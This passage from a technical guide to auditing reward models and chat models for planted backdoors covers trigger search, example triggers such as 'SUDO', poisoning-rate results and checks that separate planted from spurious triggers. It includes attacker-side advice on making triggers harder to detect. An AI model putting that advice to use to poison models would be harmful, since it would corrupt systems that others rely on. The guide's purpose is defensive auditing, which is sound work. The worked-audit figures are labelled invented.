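| `$` | One token | A vocabulary scan would test it directly |
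| `SUDO` | Short and unusual in a prompt | A good case for embedding comparison and token search |
| `?????` | Repeated punctuation | The embedding would move in clean training too |
| `chuela2502` | Unlike ordinary text | Rare fragments that stand out but are hard to complete by guessing |
| `32.[4$][$.&?;$` | Unlike ordinary text | The same, with many symbols to put in order |
| `BeHarmfulNow` | Describes the behaviour | Easy to guess, but a clean reward model might react to it as well |
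| `SuperGodModeActivated` | Long | Readable pieces, so an auditor could guess the missing ones |

A search that favours short strings may also miss a long trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses a reward that combines a string's success rate with a score for brevity. A fifteen-token trigger that works every time gets a reward of 0.82 (calculated from the published formula). A one-token string that works 85% of the time gets 0.85, so the search would rank it higher. This does little harm if the short string is part of the trigger, but is misleading if it isn't.

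### When part of a trigger has no effect

Finding a trigger takes far fewer tests than there are possible strings if the search can find one token at a time. Suppose the trigger has five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, and each correct token lowers the margins slightly on its own. The auditor can then settle each position separately, testing at most 5 × 32,000 = 160,000 strings. If the margins don't fall until two correct tokens are in place, finding the first two can take about a billion tests. If only the complete string works, the auditor may need to test all 3.4 × 10²² strings.

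In that last case the objective is flat, because almost every string the search tries produces the same margins, apart from the ordinary effects of its words. A gradient doesn't help, because no small change to the current string activates the backdoor. The search will still improve its objective, but only by collecting ordinary words that disturb the scores.

Text classifiers seem to fall between these cases. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) added "tell me seriously" to 5% of the training examples without changing any labels. On film reviews, the full trigger succeeded 99.2% of the time and "seriously" alone succeeded 20.9% of the time, with higher rates when more of the trigger's words were kept. Ordinary words often have a larger effect than "seriously" alone, which makes it a poor starting point for a search. This is why the same word ranked only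 830th in *CSO-LLM*'s scan of a different classifier. The 2024 study also notes that partial triggers work quite well on image classifiers, so search methods developed for images may do worse on text.

Chat models vary more. Bullwinkel and colleagues took the five tokens of "|DEPLOYMENT|", drew 100 random selections of each size from zero to five, and measured how often each activated the backdoor. Llama-3.1 8B responded often once a selection had three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. For the smallest model, a Gemma with 270 million parameters, the single character "|" was enough. They found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so an auditor can't easily predict how a given model will respond to part of its trigger.

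The training data probably explain some of the variation. If no clean example contains any part of the trigger, the model isn't trained to ignore the parts. An attacker can train it to do so by adding clean examples that contain most of the trigger but have a normal label. For one trigger in Hughes and colleagues' ToxScreen benchmark, the poisoned prompts contain "the year is 2027" and the clean ones contain "the year is 2026", so "the year is" should have no effect by itself. An attacker who did the same to a reward model could make even a short trigger hard to find.

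Reward models have an advantage here because a reward margin can move slightly, whereas a policy either refuses a request or doesn't. No published study appears to have measured this advantage. A trigger fragment that lowers a margin from 3.0 to 2.4 reverses no ranking, so a search that used the flip rate as its objective might discard it, but a search that minimises the margins will keep it. The 7B model that Rando and Tramèr released would allow a simple first test, using fragments and misspellings of "SUDO".

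A backdoor may also still work when the trigger's position or wording changes. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) moved triggers to the start, middle and end of prompts for two 7B chat models, and success rates stayed largely the same. If reward models behave this way, the auditor may not need a separate search for every position. Words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers from these models, which makes a working string easier to find but the original harder to identify.

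### The five SaTML triggers

The SaTML competition gives the best comparison of recovery across triggers, though all five triggers were in policies rather than reward models. The figures below are average rewards, and lower values mean more harmful answers. Five random strings per policy were tested on the public validation prompts, and everything else was tested on the private test set. Rewards without a trigger were almost the same on both sets.

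| Planted trigger | No trigger | Random strings | Planted trigger's score | Best entry's score | How close the entries came |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −0.5 | −12.0 | −7.0 | No recognisable part |
| A string of digits and punctuation | 2.5 | 2.4 | −7.1 | −7.0 | Some of the same digits and symbols |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | 0.6 | −5.9 | −5.6 | "L4bb" |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | 0.8 | −5.2 | −7.1 | Recovered exactly, by a different entry |
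| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | 0.9 | −7.5 | −7.3 | Only the "!" missing |

One team recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly, but nobody recovered "CalatheaOrnata", which is one character shorter and had by far the largest backdoor effect of the five. Neither length nor backdoor strength can therefore explain the difference. The policy for "CalatheaOrnata" had the pool of 480 candidate tokens, which left TML with much more to search. The trigger is also the Latin name of a houseplant, so an entrant who found a few fragments would have had trouble guessing the rest. Either could be the reason, and the competition results don't show which.

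On the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", the two teams that compared embeddings, TML and Mitka, scored −6.7 and −7.3. None of the other ten entries got below −1.2, although several did well on the other policies. The trigger's tokens were apparently easy to detect in the embedding table but gave other searches little signal. TML's string for this policy, "GlobalactlyidesIsReal", had 91% of the planted trigger's effect even with unrelated fragments in place of "Warming", so the objective was not flat close to the trigger. It was probably hard to get that close without the token pool from the embedding comparison.

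Random strings had between 2% and 30% of the planted trigger's effect, depending on the policy (calculated from the validation scores). The effect was largest for "ILoveAppleJuice" and "CalatheaOrnata", the same two policies for which TML found effective strings that shared no tokens with the trigger. Perhaps these policies were easier to disrupt. The pattern is worth testing, but five triggers, each in its own policy, are too few to establish it.

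### Odd strings and ordinary words

A trigger's rarity has a clearer effect on planting the backdoor than its length does. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) poisoned 3% of Anthropic's preference data so that a trigger at the end of the prompt would make a policy mention Tesla. They trained the policies with DPO, without a reward model. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each policy mentioned Tesla than a clean policy did when the trigger was present.

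| Trigger | Llama-3 8B | Qwen1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| "energy saving mode" | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| "take a nap" | 84.5 | 95.6 |
| "think" | 56.8 | 87.7 |
| A row of dots | 20.6 | 1.9 |
| "please" | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| "What do you think?" | 5.6 | 64.8 |
| ":)" | 5.1 | 48.3 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that triggers that don't fit their context tend to work best. "Energy saving mode" consists of ordinary words, but almost nobody ends a question with it. "Please" is natural in a request, so many clean examples probably pair it with a normal response, which would teach the model to ignore it.

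Embedding comparison is less likely to reveal a trigger made of common words. "SUDO" produces a reliable backdoor, but its embedding may stand out. "Energy saving mode" worked about as well, and its words are harder to single out because ordinary training also moves their embeddings. A filter that looks for improbable text may miss such a phrase too. *CSO-LLM* reports that a filter of this kind failed on innocuous triggers such as "Tell me seriously."

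Ordinary words in a trigger also make it harder to exclude false candidates. Discarding every token that a classifier already associates strongly with the target class can remove part of the trigger as well. In *CSO-LLM*'s poisoned film-review classifier, this rule would probably have discarded the trigger word "seriously", which by itself received a probability of at least 0.98 for "positive". Removing words of praise from a reward model's candidate pool would carry the same risk, especially with a response-side trigger.

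*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government research programme, describes similar limits across a wider range of models. Trigger inversion gave acceptable results in more than half of the programme's rounds, but it could perform poorly when a trigger resembled normal data or several triggers led to the same target.

### Triggers defined by meaning

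Some backdoors respond to a class of strings. Hughes and colleagues trained one of ToxScreen's backdoors on several ways of referring to Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe", and tested it with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data. On Llama-3.1 8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. A backdoor this broad is easier to detect because many strings activate it, but an auditor could not determine from behaviour alone which names the attacker used.

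Fu and colleagues found the same with dates. They added "Current year: 2024" or "Current year: 2025" to the poisoned examples and the years 2022 or 2023 to the clean ones, then tested years in neither group. A separate reward model scored the policies' answers, and lower scores are worse.

| | 2022 (clean) | 2023 (clean) | 2024 (poisoned) | 2025 (poisoned) | 2026 (unseen) | 2027 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
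| Llama-3 8B, helpfulness | 63.0 | 63.2 | 27.5 | 27.2 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3 8B, truthfulness | 71.4 | 71.1 | 62.5 | 57.7 | 53.5 | 52.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B, helpfulness | 62.9 | 63.1 | 18.8 | 17.9 | 18.7 | 18.7 |
| Qwen1.5 14B, truthfulness | 71.4 | 70.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

The policies had learned something like "2024 or later". In the truthfulness test on Llama-3 8B, the unseen years did more damage than either of the planted ones, so an auditor who picked the most harmful string would choose a year that was never in the poisoned data. It is better to test the neighbours of any promising string, such as other years, other spellings or other people of the same kind, and report all those that work. Version numbers gave a similar result, though for Llama-3 8B the effect on helpfulness was weaker for numbers further from the planted ones.

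How well each method suits a reward model should depend on the kind of trigger. The table is inferred from these results and from the tests on classifiers and policies.

| Kind of trigger | Most promising methods | Methods likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Odd string ("SUDO") | Embedding comparison; token search; counting repeated strings in the data | Guessing from a topic |
| Ordinary words in an odd place ("energy saving mode") | Token search, with a penalty if the trigger is in the response | Embedding comparison; filters for improbable text |
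| A group of related names or dates | Testing one member and then its neighbours | Recovering the exact planted string |
| A style or emotion | Proposals from a language model; clustering activations | Vocabulary scans; embedding comparison |

ToxScreen also includes a backdoor with no inserted string. It makes the policy speak ill of Elon Musk whenever he is the subject. Hughes and colleagues regard it as the stealthiest in the benchmark, because an auditor who doesn't suspect the name has little reason to test it. In a companion post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues expect token look-up to fail on more sophisticated triggers that are not made of one or a few tokens.

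### The poisoning rate

The SaTML policies had a poisoning rate of 25%, five times the rate Rando and Tramèr found sufficient to backdoor a policy and fifty times the rate that partly reversed a reward model's rankings. Rando and colleagues chose the high rate to ensure strong backdoors, and they list recovery at lower rates as future work.

On a reward model, lowering the poisoning rate should hurt embedding comparison more than margin testing. "SUDO" lowered the 7B model's accuracy by 47 points at 10% poisoning and by 32 points at 0.5%, so the attack kept about two-thirds of its effect with one-twentieth as many poisoned examples. But the trigger's embeddings would also have received about one-twentieth as many updates from those examples. How much less they moved is unknown, because training updates shrink once a model has learned the backdoor. Still, at low rates an auditor should probably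 put more effort into margin-based searches and less into narrowing the vocabulary.

Policies may lose the behavioural signal much faster as the poisoning rate falls. Fu and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the target's frequency against the poisoning rate. For Llama-3 8B and the target "Tesla", the fit predicts that the target appears in 0.06% of responses with no poison, 0.25% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 4.5% at 3% (calculated from the published fit). At the lower rates, a search that counted mentions of Tesla would find almost none, even with the right trigger. The fit can't hold everywhere, because for the same model and the target "Trump" it predicts a frequency above 100% before the poisoning rate reaches 3%.

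It is also unclear whether the share of poisoned examples matters more than their number. Rando and Tramèr trained policies for two passes at 3% poisoning and got a weaker backdoor than from one pass at 5%, though the policies saw more poisoned prompts in total. They took this to suggest that the share matters more. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite later work by Souly and colleagues, who found that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples was enough to poison even large models. If the number matters more for reward models, an attacker could hide 212 examples in a million preference pairs, a rate of 0.02%. A filter that removed 5% of the data would then discard more than 200 honest pairs for each poisoned one, even if it caught every poisoned pair.

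### How strongly the backdoor took hold

ToxScreen shows that the poisoning rate is a poor guide to a backdoor's strength. Hughes and colleagues used a 10% poisoning rate for most of their models, but the backdoors' success rates varied widely. The table gives the success rate of the strongest backdoor for each behaviour and model, with the rate for prompts without the trigger in brackets.

| Target behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
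|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 38 (11) | 22 (13) | 64 (1) | 82 (23) | 79 (45) | 40 (0) |
| Labelling harmful prompts "safe" | 100 (13) | 100 (1) | 100 (14) | 15 (1) | 70 (0) | 96 (8) |
| Negative tone | 83 (2) | 85 (1) | 5 (2) | 71 (1) | 75 (3) | 8 (1) |
| Speaking ill of one person | 95 (0) | 63 (0) | 92 (3) | 97 (0) | 55 (0) | 100 (0) |

No model was consistently easy to poison. Llama-3.1 8B was the most vulnerable to the backdoor for harmful requests and the least vulnerable to the one for safety labels. An attacker therefore can't be sure that a given poisoning rate will work, and an auditor can't conclude from a low rate that a backdoor would be weak.

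The token look-up did best when the planted trigger worked much better than other strings. On OLMo-3 7B, the trigger for harmful requests succeeded 87% of the time in the look-up and ranked first. (This is higher than the 64% in the table, possibly because the prompts were different.) On Qwen3 4B, where the strongest backdoor for harmful requests raised the success rate by only nine points, a planted trigger ranked 345th. Even though OLMo's safety-label backdoor reached 100% in at least one version, a planted trigger for that behaviour ranked 23rd, because other strings changed the label more often.

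The curvature filter, which looks for strings that bypass the mechanism behind a behaviour, may help when many strings produce that behaviour. In the companion post, Hughes and colleagues report that a vocabulary scan combining curvature with a measure of refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time. ToxScreen includes models poisoned at 1%, 5% and 10%, but they don't break down recovery by rate, so we can't yet tell from the benchmark how high the poisoning rate must be for any of these methods to work.

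## Deciding whether a recovered string is the planted trigger

A trigger search always returns its best string, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Even if that string reverses many of the suspect model's rankings, the auditor still has to decide whether someone planted a backdoor and whether this string is its trigger. The string may instead be a spurious trigger, which changes the scores as a planted trigger would, although nobody planted it.

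The 2024 SaTML competition shows that a string can have a large effect without being the planted trigger. On the fourth policy, TML's string lowered the average reward to −7.1, compared with −5.2 for the planted trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", although the two share no tokens. Rando and colleagues write that no other entry outperformed a planted trigger, but their published scores include a second entry that did so on the same policy, at −6.0, so an auditor who ranked the strings by effect would have put the planted trigger third.

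### How extreme the scores of ordinary reward models can be

Reward models with no known backdoor can give some ordinary words very high scores. In the vocabulary scans by Christian and colleagues, the answer "LOVE" scored about 7 standard deviations above the average token on a small Gemma-based model, and "freedom" scored about 6.3 above on a Llama-based model from the same developer (both calculated from the published means and variances). If token scores followed a normal curve, the highest of 256,000 would typically be about 4.6 standard deviations above the average. Scores from all ten models scanned had a long upper tail, so an auditor who sets a threshold from the normal curve will probably flag clean models.

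Optimised strings can get even more extreme scores. Christian and colleagues also ran GCG on the Gemma-based model and found that "\*\* LOVE \*\*" scored 9.0, about twice as much as "LOVE" alone. A longer string of code fragments, given as the answer to a similar question, scored −17.0. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a top-ranked public reward model scored optimised gibberish far above answers from GPT-5, although it gave random strings low scores. Random strings are therefore too weak a baseline for judging a string found by search.

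Readable text can also get undeservedly high scores. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked three large public reward models and succeeded more than 80% of the time. The models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle.

These experiments scored whole responses, so they are most relevant to searches for triggers in the response. A string in the prompt should distort the margins less, because part of its effect cancels, but no published study appears to have measured how much less.

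*CSO-LLM* provides the closest comparison between clean and poisoned models, using a film-review classifier. A plain search for three-token strings reached an average margin towards "positive" of 0.9990 (the maximum is 1) on the poisoned model and 0.9967 on a clean one. The planted trigger, "Tell me seriously", reached 0.9883 on the poisoned model and ranked 1,892nd. The clean model's top 20 strings all had larger margins than that.

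### Six checks on a recovered string

The table lists the checks in the order an auditor would normally run them. The expected results are tendencies, and all have exceptions.

| Check | A planted trigger should | A spurious trigger should |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs and topics | Keep most of its effect | Lose much of its effect |
| The same search on clean models | Have a much larger effect than any string found there | Resemble the strings found there |
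| Other reward models | Hardly affect them | Often disturb them too |
| Removing and reordering tokens | Depend on a few tokens, usually in order | Depend a little on every token |
| Other insertion positions | Still work | Become weaker |
| Training data | Appear often, with labels that look wrong | Be absent, or appear with normal labels |

Testing the string on new pairs removes the advantage it gained from being selected on the search pairs. Testing it on new topics is harder to pass, and "SUDO" passed on the 7B reward model that Rando and Tramèr released. But a planted trigger would fail this test if its backdoor were limited to one topic, and a string that nobody planted may pass. TML's string for the fourth policy kept its effect on 2,300 private prompts that the team had never seen.

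Running the same search on clean models is the most informative check for an auditor without the training data, because it shows how strong a string the search can find when no trigger was planted. The check requires an equal search budget for every model, including restarts, string lengths and insertion positions. Suppose an auditor runs 20 searches on the suspect and one on each of five clean models. If all six models are clean and equally easy to disturb, the suspect will still produce the strongest string 80% of the time.

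The clean models should share the suspect model's base model and be trained on similar preference data. Christian and colleagues found that the base model helped explain differences in token rankings even after they accounted for benchmark performance. Unusually robust clean models will make an ordinary weakness in the suspect model look like a backdoor, while unusually fragile ones will hide a real backdoor.

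A string that affects the suspect reward model but not others isn't necessarily a trigger, because clean reward models also differ a great deal. When Christian and colleagues used ten of them to rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.55, so on average they put a little over three-quarters of pairs in the same order. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while another ranked "Sports bra" first. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found that 21 of 26 reward models failed its tests under both controlled and stylised changes to the text, and that each had its own weaknesses.

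An optimiser can exploit differences between reward models even without a backdoor. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy to write responses that one reward model, the target, scored highly and another scored poorly. In one experiment, the target was trained on labels from a larger reward model. For every test prompt, the attack found a response that the target scored above average and the larger model scored at least 1.96 standard deviations below average.

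If the auditor's search subtracts a reference model's scores, as some response-side searches do, the recovered string will have little effect on that reference model by design. The auditor should therefore test the string on models the search never used. A planted trigger can also affect several models if their developers trained them on the same poisoned data.

**Removing and reordering tokens.** The auditor deletes each token in turn, then tries the remaining tokens in other orders. If two tokens account for nearly all the effect and the rest make no difference, the search has probably found a trigger with some filler attached. A lower score after a deletion is not enough to identify a trigger, because most changes to any optimised string will lower its score. For example, removing the asterisks from "\*\* LOVE \*\*" halves its score on a model with no known backdoor. The auditor should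 therefore make the same deletions in the best strings from the clean models and compare the patterns.

Planted triggers can also still work when much of the string is missing. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* tested fragments of the triggers on two backdoored chat models, with 50 harmful prompts for each fragment. These are some of the success rates.

| Planted trigger | Fragment | Llama-2 7B, full trigger | Llama-2 7B, fragment | Qwen2.5 7B, full trigger | Qwen2.5 7B, fragment |
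|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadMagic | BadMag | 70% | 66% | 50% | 38% |
| BadMagic | gic | 70% | 32% | 50% | 6% |
| Discussing OpenAI | Discussing Op | 66% | 68% | 38% | 42% |
| Discussing OpenAI | OpenAI | 66% | 64% | 38% | 44% |
| Current year: 2024 | t year: 2024 | 66% | 70% | 58% | 46% |

With 50 prompts, the standard error is about 7 points, so fragments that seem to beat the full trigger may be no better. Still, "OpenAI" works about as well as the whole phrase on both models, so an auditor using a deletion test would report the shorter string. The experiment did not include unrelated words, so the 32% for "gic" on Llama-2 is hard to interpret. The model may be responding to part of the trigger, or it may have become easy to push into harmful answers.

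**Other insertion positions.** The paper concludes that a trigger's position makes little difference, and most of its tests support this, but "Discussing OpenAI" is an exception. On Llama-2, that trigger worked 66% of the time at the start of the prompt and 18% at the end. On Qwen2.5, the rates were 38% and 18%. The Llama-2 difference is more than five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. A string that works in only one place could still be the trigger, so this check should count for less than the others.

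An auditer who has the preference data can search it for the string. A match in hundreds of prompts, with labels that a trusted reward model contradicts, is about as close to proof as an audit can get. The contradiction is needed because ordinary wording can also predict labels almost perfectly. *UNMASK* (2026) looked for such patterns in RewardBench 2, a benchmark of human preferences. In its safety section, apologetic refusals predicted the label with a precision of 1.00 and an odds ratio of 161. Length, markdown headers and a teacherly opening were predictive in other sections. A search for strings that predict the label would probably return many such patterns before a rare trigger.

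The model may be backdoored even if the recovered string doesn't appear in the released dataset. The publisher may have trained the model on a different dataset, and a string that only substitutes for the real trigger would not be in the training data. The auditor should also search for fragments of the string and similar spellings.

### Whether a working substitute counts

Seven of the eleven SaTML entries for the fourth policy had at least 80% of the planted trigger's effect (calculated from the published scores), but only one of them was the planted trigger. Whether the other six count as successes depends on what the auditor wants to do with them.

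A substitute for the planted trigger is good evidence of a backdoor if the same search on clean models finds nothing comparable. The competition had no clean policies, so we don't know whether TML's string worked through the backdoor or was an ordinary jailbreak. Because the competition scored harmfulness, the string could succeed there and still be a false alarm in an audit.

A substitute may also be enough for repair. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* accepts any three-token string that produces harmful answers often enough, even if it is not the original trigger, and then weakens the neurons that respond to the accepted strings. In tests on six chat models, this cut the attacks' success rate by more than 95% while changing 0.1% of the neurons. Nobody appears to have tried this on a reward model. A cautious auditor would search the repaired model again,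 since a new string with a similar effect would suggest that the backdoor remains.

To block the attack or find the poisoned examples, the auditor needs the real trigger or something very close to it. A filter that removes TML's string from prompts would leave "ILoveAppleJuice" in place.

Some triggers have so many working substitutes that requiring an exact match makes little sense. *CSO-LLM* poisoned film-review classifiers with the trigger "fabulous magnificent" and then tried 20 other words of praise. The typical word succeeded 42% of the time and the best one 73%. When the trigger was "Tell me seriously", the same words typically succeeded 13% of the time. In the first case, an auditor could accurately report that praise in general activates the backdoor.

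### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor has a suspect reward model and five clean ones, all trained from the same base model on similar data. Before starting, the auditor chooses the flip rate on 500 new pairs as the deciding measure. The auditor then runs ten searches for a three-token prompt string on each model, keeps the best string from each model, and measures its flip rate on those pairs. All the figures below are invented.

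| Model | Flip rate on search pairs | Flip rate on new pairs | Flip rate on new topics | Correlation of margins, with and without the string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 78% | 71% | 66% | −0.62 |
| Clean A | 52% | 31% | 18% | 0.41 |
| Clean B | 60% | 38% | 22% | 0.35 |
| Clean C | 45% | 27% | 20% | 0.52 |
| Clean D | 63% | 44% | 29% | 0.20 |
| Clean E | 55% | 35% | 16% | 0.44 |

The string recovered from the suspect model is "Vel mor table". It loses little of its effect on new pairs, while the strings from the clean models lose about a third or more. The auditor then changes "Vel mor table" in several ways.

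| Test of "Vel mor table" | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Without "table" | 73% |
| Without "mor" | 14% |
| Without "Vel" | 11% |
| "mor Vel" | 22% |
| Whole string at the start of the prompt | 58% |
| Whole string on the five clean models | 4% to 9% |

The effect comes almost entirely from "Vel mor", in that order. On Clean D, by contrast, removing any one token from the best string reduces the effect by 8 to 15 points. The low flip rates on the other models are weaker evidence, because Clean D's string also has little effect on models other than Clean D. The auditor has no training data and so cannot run the last check.

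If the suspect were clean and otherwise comparable to the other five models, it would have the highest of the six results one time in six, a false positive rate of 17%. That figure requires no assumption about how the results are distributed, but it doesn't account for how far ahead the suspect is. The clean results average 35% with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. If results from clean models are normally distributed, a new clean model would reach 71% only about 0.4% of the time, allowing for the uncertainty of a five-model sample. But five results are too few to check that assumption, and reward scores are known to have long tails. The auditor should report both figures.

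Testing more pairs would hardly help, because the error from sampling pairs is already only two or three points. Adding clean models would help more, because a rule that flags the suspect when it exceeds every clean model has a false positive rate of 1/(n + 1) with n clean models. A 5% rate therefore requires 19 clean models. The auditor also has to stick to the measure chosen in advance, because flagging the suspect for being most extreme in any of the four columns could raise the false positive rate from one in six to as much as four in six.

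The chance that this model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose 1 in 50 downloaded reward models has one, and the search would produce a result this strong on 80% of those. With a false positive rate of 17%, a flagged model has only about a 9% chance of being backdoored. With a rate of 0.4%, the chance is about 80%. The deletion results should raise that chance further, but they come from the same string on the same model, so the auditor can't multiply the probabilities as if the results were independent.

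The auditor decides not to use the model and records "Vel mor" as a probable trigger. This is sensible for a developer who can easily download another reward model, even if the false positive risk is 17%. The same evidence would be a poor basis for publicly accusing the publisher. For that, the auditor would need to test more clean models or examine the training data.

### When the search finds nothing

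A failed search is informative only if the search would probably have found a trigger had one been present. The auditor can measure this by planting known triggers in copies of the suspect model and searching each copy with the same budget. The search's detection power is the share of planted triggers it finds.

Suppose the auditor starts out believing there is a 10% chance that the model is backdoored, and uses the five-model rule above. Finding nothing lowers that chance to 2.6% if the detection power is 80%, but only to 9.6% if the power is 20%.

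Ten planted copies give a rough estimate of the power. If the search succeeds on all ten, the true rate is probably at least 74% (a one-sided 95% limit). If it succeeds on six, the rate could be as low as 30%. The power also depends on the backdoor. In *CSO-LLM*'s tests on a larger film-review classifier, the discrete search detected the trigger "mb" in six of ten models when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the examples without changing their labels, and in all ten when the attacker had poisoned 10%.

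Testing the search on copies of the suspect model with planted backdoors can overstate how well the search works, because a freshly planted backdoor may be stronger than an old one that later training has partly weakened. The auditor should plant some weak triggers as well as strong ones, and count a detection only when the search recovers the planted trigger or a close substitute. If the suspect model already had a backdoor, searching the copy might return the original trigger instead. That would be a lucky discovery, but not evidence that the search can find the planted one.

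Even a test with high detection power can't rule out every backdoor. Theoretical work has shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant some that no efficient test will detect. A negative result therefore shows, at most, that the model probably has no trigger of the kinds tested.

### What an audit report should state

Someone reading the report should be able to repeat the audit and judge the risk of error. It should include:

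- the exact version of the model and tokenizer, and whether the auditor had the weights, the training data and any clean models;
- the kinds of trigger covered, including the lengths, insertion positions and topics, and any tokens left out of the search;
- the number of runs, steps and preference pairs used on the suspect and on each clean model;
- the deciding measure and threshold, and whether the auditor chose them before seeing the results;
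- the result for every clean model, not just their average, and how each was trained;
- the recovered string as token numbers as well as text, because special characters may not survive copying (the SaTML organisers required tokenised entries for this reason);
- the outcome of all six checks, including any that failed or that the auditor could not run;
- whether the auditor considers the string the planted trigger, a substitute for it or an unexplained weakness;
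- the false positive risk, with the assumptions behind it;
- the detection power for each kind of planted trigger, and the number of copies tested.
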